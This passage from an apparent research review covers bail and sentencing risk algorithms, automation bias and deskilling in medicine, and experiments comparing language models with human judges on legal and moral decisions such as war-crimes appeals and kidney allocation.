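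The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar records and scores, so an administrator could not have identified them from override rates alone. Experience, political party and legal training did not distinguish them either, although former police officers were less likely to be among them.

The better and weaker judges seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were harsher on defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, neither of which predicts risk well, and gave too little weight to factors that do, such as a charge of violence against an adult. In a survey, they also placed more importance on race and other demographic characteristics, while the better judges placed more on mental health, drug use and how much money the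 defendant had.

The weaker judges also became stricter after a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate did not detectably change. The later defendants had nothing to do with the crime, and detaining more of them did not reduce misconduct.

Judges in this city usually decided from a written report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Little of the better judges' advantage can therefore come from seeing the defendant, though supporters of combining people and machines often suppose that judges learn something that way. The better judges mostly had the same papers as everyone else but read them more intelligently, and a future algorithm might be able to use those papers too.

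Angelova and colleagues consider the estimates for individual judges too noisy to measure each judge's performance reliably. Still, judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, so luck cannot explain all of the differences between judges. A court could therefore try giving more discretion to judges who have used it well, though it would need years of records to identify them. Defendants might also object that the amount of discretion allowed in their case should not depend on which judge they get.

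These results are compatible with those from Dane County, though the two seem to point in opposite directions. The Dane County judge may have been a good one. The tools also differed, and only the mid-Atlantic comparison held the release rate constant. Together, the results suggest that courts should not expect a single answer to whether judges improve on algorithms.

Angelova and colleagues also tested whether judges' values could explain some of the apparent mistakes. A judge who cares much more about violence than about missed court dates might look unskilled if both are counted equally. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Judges may have had other aims, but the law in this city allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct.

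### Virginia's sentencing tool

At sentencing, judges may lawfully consider blame and rehabilitation as well as risk. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines what happened when Virginia gave its judges a risk tool for sentencing. The state wanted to keep a quarter of its nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, to make room for violent offenders serving longer terms. From 2002, officials scored eligible people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences on facts such as age, sex, employment and criminal record. If the score was low enough, the judge's worksheet had a box ticked to recommend an alternative to jail or prison.

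An earlier version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), compared offenders just below the cut-off with those just above it, who were almost equally risky. Those who got the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed the recommendation for fewer than half of the people who received it. Offenders with higher scores got longer sentences, so the overall rate of incarceration did not fall. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell either.

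One reason was that judges often gave young offenders lenient sentences despite their high risk scores. Being young raised an offender's score because young people reoffend more, but judges have traditionally regarded the young as less to blame. The tool still raised young offenders' chance of being locked up by about 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. The researchers estimate that if judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points, and young offenders' sentences would have grown by 53% relative to those of older offenders.

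A judge who gives a risky 19-year-old a lenient sentence may know exactly how risky he is and still think that a long sentence would wrong him more than it would wrong a man of 40. In the terms of the detention example, she would agree about p but give him a higher L. Her sentence looks like an error if it is judged only by the standard of prediction. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that the same reluctance to jail young people affects bail decisions, and that simulations such as the New York study may therefore exaggerate how often judges misjudge risk.

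A judge can make this allowance only if she knows that youth is behind the high score. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) warns that a judge who doesn't know this may treat the score as a sign of worse character and punish a young offender more for his youth, which would normally count in his favour. It cites a survey in which only 29% of Virginia judges were "very familiar" with their tool, and 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it.

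Judges also used their discretion to be more lenient to white offenders with high scores than to Black offenders with the same scores. Statewide, the researchers found no evidence that the tool had changed racial disparities, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black offenders' sentences. Disparities grew in the courts where the tool had the most influence, partly because Black offenders had higher scores and partly because judges sentenced them more harshly than white offenders with the same scores. If judges had always followed the tool, the second cause would have disappeared, but young offenders would have been treated much more harshly. A legislature might prefer to let judges depart from the tool because of an offender's age but require them to give written reasons, which it could check for racial bias.

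The tool's influence also faded, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that judges did not find it useful. Prosecutors probably contributed to these patterns, since nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors often negotiate the sentence as part of the plea.

### Advice as protection

Recommendations can change decisions without giving judges any new information. Kentucky judges already had risk predictions when the state began adding recommendations to some cases. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, even when the predictions stayed the same, as McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*.

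Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes how much blame a judge risks for a decision. If a defendant commits a crime after release, the public may blame the judge who released him. A judge who followed official advice can share that blame, while one who ignored a warning is more exposed. This would also explain a finding in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024). Judges facing a competitive election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants changed little throughout.

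For sex offenders, Virginia gave judges a separate tool that could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence, by 50%, 100% or 300% depending on the score. Judges gave longer sentences to offenders with high scores, but surprisingly, sentences for rape fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac hypothesize that judges felt able to be more lenient because a low score protected them from criticism. Even if they are wrong, the result shows that a tool's effects can differ greatly from what its designers intended.

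*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal court judges, points out that relying on a score that misrepresents a defendant's risk can damage a judge's legitimacy. A judge who worries about this has a reason to rely less on the score, even if it is accurate on average.

### Why an accurate tool may change little

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi organise research on AI in criminal courts around whether a tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether judges decide better when they have it. They compare these questions to the stages of testing a new drug, because success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. An accurate tool might still be less accurate than the judges, and a tool that predicts better than they do might not improve their decisions if they ignore it.

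A short calculation shows how a useful tool can have almost no visible effect. It improves accuracy only by changing decisions, and some of those changes will be for the worse. Let c be the share of all decisions that the tool changes, and r the share of those changes that are improvements. The share of correct decisions then rises by

c × r − c × (1 − r) = c × (2r − 1).

If the PSA changed about 5.6% of the decisions in Dane County, and 60% of those changes were improvements and the rest made decisions worse, accuracy would rise by about 1.1 percentage points. A trial with about 950 cases in each group could easily fail to detect a difference this small. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reasonably conclude from the trial that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice, but the result does not rule out a small benefit or a small harm.

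Making judges follow the tool more often would increase c, but it would help only if r were above a half, which it may not have been in Dane County. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that the best policy was to show the judge the PSA only when all three of its scores indicated a high risk. This would have reduced errors by only about one case in 100.

A score may also add little to what a judge already knows. She can read a defendant's age and criminal record in the file, so a formula based on them can mainly help her weigh them consistently. Reoffending is also hard to predict. Stevenson and Doleac tried to build a better tool for Virginia, and even under ideal conditions its predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. Both their tool and the state's could still sort many offenders by risk, but it is unclear how much of this judges already knew.

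Some other studies report more encouraging results, but their evidence is weaker. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which the odds of incarceration with risk tools were 0.63 times the odds without them. If half of all defendants would be locked up without the tools, about 39% would be with them. Reoffending also fell slightly. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the meta-analysis rated the strength of the evidence as low. A county that adopts a risk tool may also be trying to reduce its jail population in other ways, and a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole reduction to the tool.

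Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review may have missed some studies because it relied on targeted searches. Nearly all the research it covers is American and concerns only a few tools, most of them simple formulas. A more powerful model that could read clinical reports and other documents might give judges information they could not easily extract themselves, but it would have to pass the same tests.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign in this research that judges use risk scores as a substitute for thinking, and they expect the declining influence of Virginia's tool to calm fears of automation bias. The high override rates show that judges do not simply follow the recommendations, but a judge who rejects a quarter of them could still be accepting some of the others without much thought. These studies counted decisions and did not record how carefully judges read each file.

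## Over-reliance and the loss of skill

To catch a machine's mistakes, people have to keep looking for them and be able to recognise them. Experiments show that people who receive a machine's advice often stop looking. It is much less certain that they also lose the ability to judge for themselves.

### Two kinds of error

Automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's output, leads to two kinds of error. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* calls them errors of commission (following wrong advice) and errors of omission (failing to act because the machine gave no prompt). A doctor makes an error of commission if she treats a patient for a heart attack because the software wrongly suggested one, and an error of omission if the software raises no alarm and she therefore sends home a patient who is having a heart attack.

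*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on each kind of error in reading mammograms. In one, 27 radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. In the other experiment, ten British readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. On the cases that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without it and 39% with it. Both experiments contained far more machine errors than a clinic would normally see, so they show that such errors can mislead people, but not how often this happens in practice.

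Errors of omission are harder for an institution to notice. If the software and the doctor both miss a problem, the records show that they agreed, and counting how often doctors override the software will not reveal the error.

Researchers can measure errors of commission by asking people for an answer before and after they see the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) recommends counting the cases in which someone first answered correctly and then switched to the machine's wrong answer. This count excludes people who would have been wrong anyway.

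### Why people stop checking

A person can learn to trust a machine too much because it is usually right. Suppose a caseworker takes ten minutes to check each recommendation, and the software is wrong in 5% of cases. She spends an average of 200 minutes checking for each error she could catch. If the software improves and is wrong in only 1% of cases, that rises to 1,000 minutes. Nearly all of her checks find nothing, so checking can seem like a waste of time when she has other work to do.

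The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure as other causes of over-reliance, though *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that the evidence on time pressure is mixed.

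Sharing responsibility can also make people less careful. A radiologist who knows that software will read the same scan may look less closely, just as she might if a colleague were reading it too. She may also worry about blame. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that a doctor could find it safer to agree with an AI than to defend overruling it. Albright gives a similar explanation for why Kentucky judges followed recommendations.

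People over-rely on other people as well. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. But a widely used AI can give the same wrong advice in thousands of hospitals, while a mistaken expert misleads a few colleagues.

### Trained doctors and wrong answers

European law expects the people who oversee high-risk AI to remain aware of automation bias, so it matters whether training protects them from it. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and his colleagues in Pakistan ran a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The training covered how to evaluate a language model's answers critically.

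The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Graders who did not know which doctors had received the errors then scored the answers.

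Doctors who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those whose recommendations contained errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnoses also scored lower with the errors, at 76.1% compared with 90.5% without them.

Training did not make these doctors immune to wrong AI advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors did worse with wrong advice than with none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which they did worse with wrong advice.

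The size of the effect also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the errors lowered scores only in the three altered cases, they lowered each of those scores by about 28 points. An AI that made equally harmful errors in 5% of cases would lower the average by only about 1.4 points, and its correct advice might well make up for that. But the patients in those cases would still bear the full effect of the error, and doctors who rarely see errors might be less alert than doctors who had just seen them in three of six cases.

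### The Polish colonoscopy study

Relying on a machine could also affect how people work after it is switched off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examined this at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and they used it on some dates but not others.

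The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before doctors started using it and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the software arrived, and in 22.4% afterwards when working without it. If using the software caused the whole drop, then in 60 of every 1,000 patients later examined without it, the doctors missed adenomas they would have found before.

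Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before the software arrived. Somebody who looked only at the later period would still think that the software helped. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may therefore have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing doctors who use it with doctors whose unaided work has already declined.

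But nobody assigned the software to clinics at random, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which might have shown whether they were. The later patients were also slightly younger and included more men. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for differences the clinics had not recorded.

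Regression to the mean may also have contributed. A clinic that has had an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three, even if nothing has changed. The falls were largest at the two clinics that started with the highest detection rates, and the rate at one of them fell 12 percentage points from almost 40%.

Critics have pointed out that the doctors found just as many advanced adenomas as before, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But the doctors found only about six per 100 colonoscopies, too few for the study to rule out a sizeable fall in detection.

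Venet Osmani, another professor quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may just have changed their habits. Either change would harm patients, but a doctor who has become less attentive might recover as soon as she makes an effort, while one who has lost the skill would need retraining.

### Later studies of unaided skill

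A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. Less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After they stopped using it, neither they nor their experienced colleagues did significantly better or worse than at the start.

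*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three new doctors who had trained with AI with three who had not. In their first 1,000 colonoscopies without AI, the AI-trained doctors found more adenomas than the others. They also seem to have spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, perhaps a habit they picked up from the software's frequent alerts. With only three doctors in each group, though, the difference may reflect the individuals more than their training.

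The table shows how often doctors found growths working without AI. Pedersen and colleagues counted polyps of at least 5 mm, while the other two studies counted adenomas, so each row is best read on its own.

| Study | Doctors | No previous use of AI | Previous use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% |
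| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3% |
| Orzeszko and colleagues | 6 newly trained | 30.3% | 35.5% |

The Norwegian result does not refute the Polish one. The Polish doctors alternated between working with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any effect may have worn off. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is also imprecise enough to be compatible with a fall to about 23%. The less experienced doctors gained more than a year of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

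Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define what such studies should measure. Their "skilling effect" is

(results without AI after a period of using it) − (results without AI if the same people had never used it).

When higher results are better, a negative number means that people have lost skill. Nobody can observe both quantities for the same doctor at the same time, so the Polish study used the doctors' earlier results in place of the second. Wang and Baiocchi instead propose randomly assigning some doctors to use AI throughout, some never to use it, and others to start or stop at different dates. They found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance had examined how behaviour changed with repeated use.

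### People who are still learning

Trainees may never acquire the skills that their seniors risk losing. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a Boston hospital, told The New York Times in *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* (2025) that he and others increasingly call this "never-skilling".

The evidence here is stronger because researchers can randomly assign people to learn with or without AI. In a trial at the AI company Anthropic, described in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 52 software engineers completed a basic coding task and then took a quiz on what they had learnt. Those who used an AI assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The AI users did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, a skill they would need to check an AI's work.

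*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 1,222 people. In one, participants worked through 11 fraction problems, and some participants had an AI that would give them the answer on request. Everyone then did three more problems without AI. Those who had used the AI condition solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for the rest. Within the AI group, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so their way of using it may not have caused the difference between these two groups.

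The whole session took about 15 minutes, too short a time for anyone to forget fractions. The AI users had practised less and may have had less patience for a hard problem, especially as their pay did not depend on their answers. Some evidence of longer-term effects comes from a study, cited in Scientific American, of accountants who had used automated software, though not AI, for more than a decade. They could no longer do several routine tasks when they lost access to it.

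An employer may not notice over-reliance or lost skill while the AI is available. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people's scores with AI overestimated how well they would do without it. A hospital that wants to know whether a trainee could catch the AI's errors has to test her without the AI.

### Moral skill

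Finding polyps and solving fractions do not involve weighing values, but the philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) that moral ability depends on practice too. She drew on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and respond well to it. Nobody can learn this from a rule book, because it grows out of moral skills that people develop by facing many situations, acting and learning from what follows. If machines take over the situations where people would have practised, fewer people will become wise. Vallor's examples include automated weapons and robots that care for the sick.

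A new judge who decides bail without an AI recommendation has to ask herself how bad it would be to jail this defendant needlessly. If a recommendation comes with every file, she may seldom ask that question. After ten years she could have signed thousands of detention orders with little practice at the value judgement the court relies on her to make.

But practice without feedback may only strengthen bad habits. A judge almost never finds out that a detention was needless, and Angelova and colleagues found no difference in experience between judges who did better than an algorithm and those who did worse. Vallor's argument is more convincing for a nurse who sees the next day how her decision affected a patient. Vallor also allowed that technology might improve moral skills, and a machine that took over a doctor's paperwork could give her more time to listen to patients.

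Almost none of this has been measured. *AI in medicine* (2026), a review of deskilling among doctors, includes ethics among the abilities at risk, but the main experiments have tested diagnosis, mathematics and coding. Wisdom is hard to measure, but researchers could start by mentioning in a case file that a defendant is the only carer for a disabled parent, then counting how many judges take this into account after working for a year with or without AI advice.

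### Values passed on through advice

People may also adopt a machine's values without noticing. Suppose a patient asks a language model whether to have an operation, and the answer begins with survival rates. She had cared more about staying independent, but she may come to see the decision as mainly about how long she will live, even if everything in the answer is true. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) calls this implicit value transmission, and argues that it happens when people treat advice that contains values as neutral information.

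Researchers have measured parts of this process separately. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite studies showing that widely used models have consistent political and cultural leanings, and controlled trials in which models changed people's stated positions at least as effectively as humans did. These findings make the worry plausible, but they do not show how often ordinary advice changes what people value, or for how long. Most studies of people who consult AI about important decisions rely on what those people say they did or intend to do, and do not observe the decisions. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno write that the systematic study of how repeated delegation affects people's ability to deliberate for themselves is "almost entirely absent". The most direct evidence from law comes from the simulated cases Green described, in which seeing a risk score led judges to give more weight to risk.

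Human advisers also pass on their values, and a good adviser, human or AI, may point out something a person had overlooked. AI advice differs partly in scale. An older judge with an unusually harsh view of drug offences might influence a dozen younger colleagues, whose other mentors would disagree with him. If every judge in a country consulted the same model, their sentences would become more consistent, but a slight harshness in the model's advice would also make them all harsher without anyone having decided that they should be.

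### Remedies and what they cost

A common suggestion is that people should decide before they see the machine's advice. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores between doctors who answered first and those who saw GPT-4's assessment first. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that doctors who answered first scored 8.9 percentage points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. They also took 57 seconds longer per case, though this difference could be due to chance. Among doctors who followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds, or about half an hour a day for a doctor with 20 such cases.

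That only weakly supports deciding first, but the trial was not designed to test that practice's main purpose. The AI's answers contained no planted errors, so doctors who relied heavily on it tended to do well. Deciding first might be more useful when the AI is wrong. It also keeps doctors in practice and leaves a record of what they thought before the AI could influence them.

Warnings about individual answers are better supported. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, next to each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour based on the average judgement of three other language models. These doctors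 scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Such warnings can save time by showing doctors where to look. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and the warning system marks seven of the wrong answers and nine of the right ones. A doctor who checks only the marked answers has 16 to check instead of 100 and can still catch seven of the ten errors. But the other three errors are unmarked, and she may trust them more than she would have without the warning system. The warnings may also work less well outside the trial, because other models can probably spot an error that a researcher has inserted more easily than one they would have made themselves.

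Explanations of the AI's reasoning take time to read and seem less useful. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that these explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias, which fits the evidence Green cites on government algorithms.

Practice is the obvious remedy for lost skill, though Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as in principle the simplest harm of its kind to treat, because an institution can restore the practice that AI displaced. In the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, people who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more, though they may have been keener to learn in the first place.

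The Polish results are a reason for caution about switching the AI off on some days to preserve skill. After the software arrived, the doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without it, and detection fell in those procedures. If AI caused the fall, that much practice did not prevent it. Detection in the later period was also 2.9 percentage points higher with the software on, so if that difference is real, every 100 colonoscopies done without it for practice would leave about three more patients with undiscovered growths.

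Doctors could practise on stored scans, which would put no patient at risk and let them check their answers at once. Judges have no answer key for value judgements, but they could decide old cases without an AI recommendation and then compare their reasons with those of colleagues. Eight cases a year, at an hour each, would take a judge about one working day.

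## Whether a machine can make value judgements well

Nobody has a list of correct value judgements to check answers against, so testing a machine on them is as hard as testing a judge. Researchers have mostly relied on four standards: agreement with what people would decide, consistency from case to case, good reasons, and sensitivity to the details of the case.

Any of these standards can mislead on its own. A machine could agree with most people and share their prejudices, or be consistent by jailing every defendant. It could give good reasons that played no part in its decision, or respond to details that should not matter, such as a defendant's accent. The standards can also conflict. A judge who makes an exception for a defendant with a disabled child is sensitive to the case, but she may be inconsistent with how another judge treats a similar defendant.

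### A war-crimes appeal

The best-known tests of language models as judges repeat experiments that researchers had already run on human judges. In the first of these experiments, reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A military chief had supported an army that attacked Muslim civilians, and a trial court had convicted him of aiding its crimes. The question on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had directed his help specifically at those crimes.

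Some of the 31 judges received a precedent under which the conviction should stand, and the rest received one under which it should fall. The researchers also varied the description of the defendant, which had no bearing on the legal question. He was either a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse.

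The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the two men's convictions differed by 45%. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent but not the defendant's character.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same case to GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model when they began the study. GPT-4o applied the precedent correctly, and its decisions did not depend on how sympathetic the defendant was. Spamann and Klöhn had seen much the same behaviour when they repeated their experiment with law students.

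Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, for instance by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or by telling it to consider sympathy, but this did not work. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a summary that the AI model Claude wrote and the researchers edited.

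### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

War crimes are far from a judge's normal work, so the second test used an ordinary case. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. A woman was severely injured while her friend was driving, and a court put her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska had no cap. The accident had happened in one of these states, and both friends lived in the other.

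The judges had to imagine that they sat in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a firm rule that judges apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which judges apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The researchers took this to be the state where both friends lived. They also varied which friend deserved more sympathy, for example by describing someone as a paramedic or a drug dealer.

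The judges chose the legally correct state 52% of the time. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and both were right every time. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party. The only models that did worse than the judges were older ones that do not work through a problem before answering, and they did only slightly worse.

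A score of 52% could come from following a policy rather than from guessing. The experiment had eight versions of the case, and several quite different policies would each give the right answer in half of them.

| Way of deciding | Right in Wyoming | Right in South Dakota | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the law of the judge's state | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 |
| Always use the law of the place of the accident | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
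| Always award full damages | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| Always favour the more sympathetic party | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 8 |

In a later summary of the experiment, Spamann and Klerman (2023) reported that judges in the South Dakota versions tended to use the law of the place of the accident anyway. Judges in both states also leaned somewhat towards the injured woman. Some of them may therefore have been following a principle other than the one the law prescribed.

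### Error or discretion

A Washington Post column described the result of the war-crimes experiment as evidence of either "the manifest fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom" (excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*).

Fallibility seems the better explanation for the war-crimes case. Remorse after a war may be a reason for a shorter sentence, but it cannot change whether a man aided a crime during it. If the judges thought his character was relevant, they could have said so and let other lawyers reply. They did not, which suggests that they either did not notice its influence or did not think they could defend it. The evidence is limited, however, because there were only 31 judges. Spamann and Klöhn also describe the precedent they used as weak, so a judge who gave it little weight may have been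 right about the law.

The other interpretation comes from legal realism, which holds that judges depart from rules for moral and political reasons. Posner and Saran explain that realists can argue these departures help the law to develop and the public to accept it. On that view, a machine that never departs from the rules would endanger the rule of law. The South Dakota standard also leaves room for judgement, so a judge who chose the "wrong" state under it may have used the discretion the law gave her.

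A judge might also have thought $250,000 too little for a severely injured woman. That is a respectable moral view, but Kansas's elected legislature had already made the opposite value judgement when it set the cap. Someone who defends the judge has to explain why the judge's view should prevail over the legislature's. That would be easy in a case of gross injustice, but a cap on damages is an ordinary political compromise.

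Posner himself is wary of machine judges. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that in an April 2026 lecture he compared AI to law students and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because students make poor judges partly for lack of experience and knowledge, and a model can follow rules as closely as students do while knowing more.

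His explanation of the resemblance is more worrying. Models learn law from what he calls the "official story", the published opinions in which judges justify their decisions with legal reasons. If judges sometimes bend a rule to avoid an injustice and never admit it, a model trained on their opinions will learn the rule but not when to bend it.

### Balancing law and justice

Because both experiments had a legally correct answer, they show that a model can keep sympathy out of a decision, but not whether it can tell when a hardship ought to count. Katz and Zamir (2026) came closer to testing this in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*. They compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. In these cases, applying a legal rule conflicted with doing justice in the particular situation.

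Katz and Zamir found that people balanced law and justice, while the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Suppose a tenant loses her right to appeal because she filed one day late after an emergency operation. A human judge might consider how late she was, why, and whether the delay harmed the landlord. Based on these findings, a model would tend to reject the appeal if told to follow the law and allow it if told to do justice, and the facts of the case would make much less difference.

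Whoever writes the instruction would then make the value judgement for every tenant at once. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference. Asking them to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would do made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people.

All three models are older than GPT-5, and newer ones may balance better. But Posner and Saran measured improvement in following the law, and a model could follow the law perfectly without getting better at recognising justified exceptions.

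### Who gets the kidney

In some decisions the law gives little guidance and the choice depends almost entirely on values. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked language models to choose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In one experiment the patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent family members. Human participants in an earlier study had made the same 14 choices, and each model made them 60 times.

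The models considered the same facts as people did but weighted them differently. They mostly agreed with the human majority in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but differed on dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependants, while most people favoured those with more. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models favoured the patient with more dependants when nothing else differed, but did not follow the human pattern when age and drinking differed too.

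The models' answers were also much less divided than people's. Minority choices made up 17.3% of people's answers and between 0.2% and 6.2% of the models'. In a further test that let respondents leave the decision to something like a coin toss, people did so more often than the models, which seldom did. One person answering the same question 60 times would probably be fairly consistent too, so these results compare one decision-maker with many. That is still the right comparison for a health service that would replace many doctors or committees with one model.

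A model can agree with people by matching as many individual choices as possible or by matching how those choices are split. Suppose 60% of people would give a kidney to a young patient who drinks, and 40% to an older one who does not. A model that always chooses the young patient will agree with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A model that copies the split, choosing the young patient in 60% of cases, will agree only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). But over 100 such pairs, the first model would give every kidney to the younger patient, whereas 100 different people deciding one pair each would give about 40 to the older patients.

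Dickerson and colleagues think that a model which always returns the same answer hides reasonable disagreement and makes its decisions harder to challenge. That criticism is fair if the model presents a close call as an obvious one. But patients may not be better off when their chances depend on who happens to be deciding. If people are torn, an open lottery would respect both sides and treat the patients equally.

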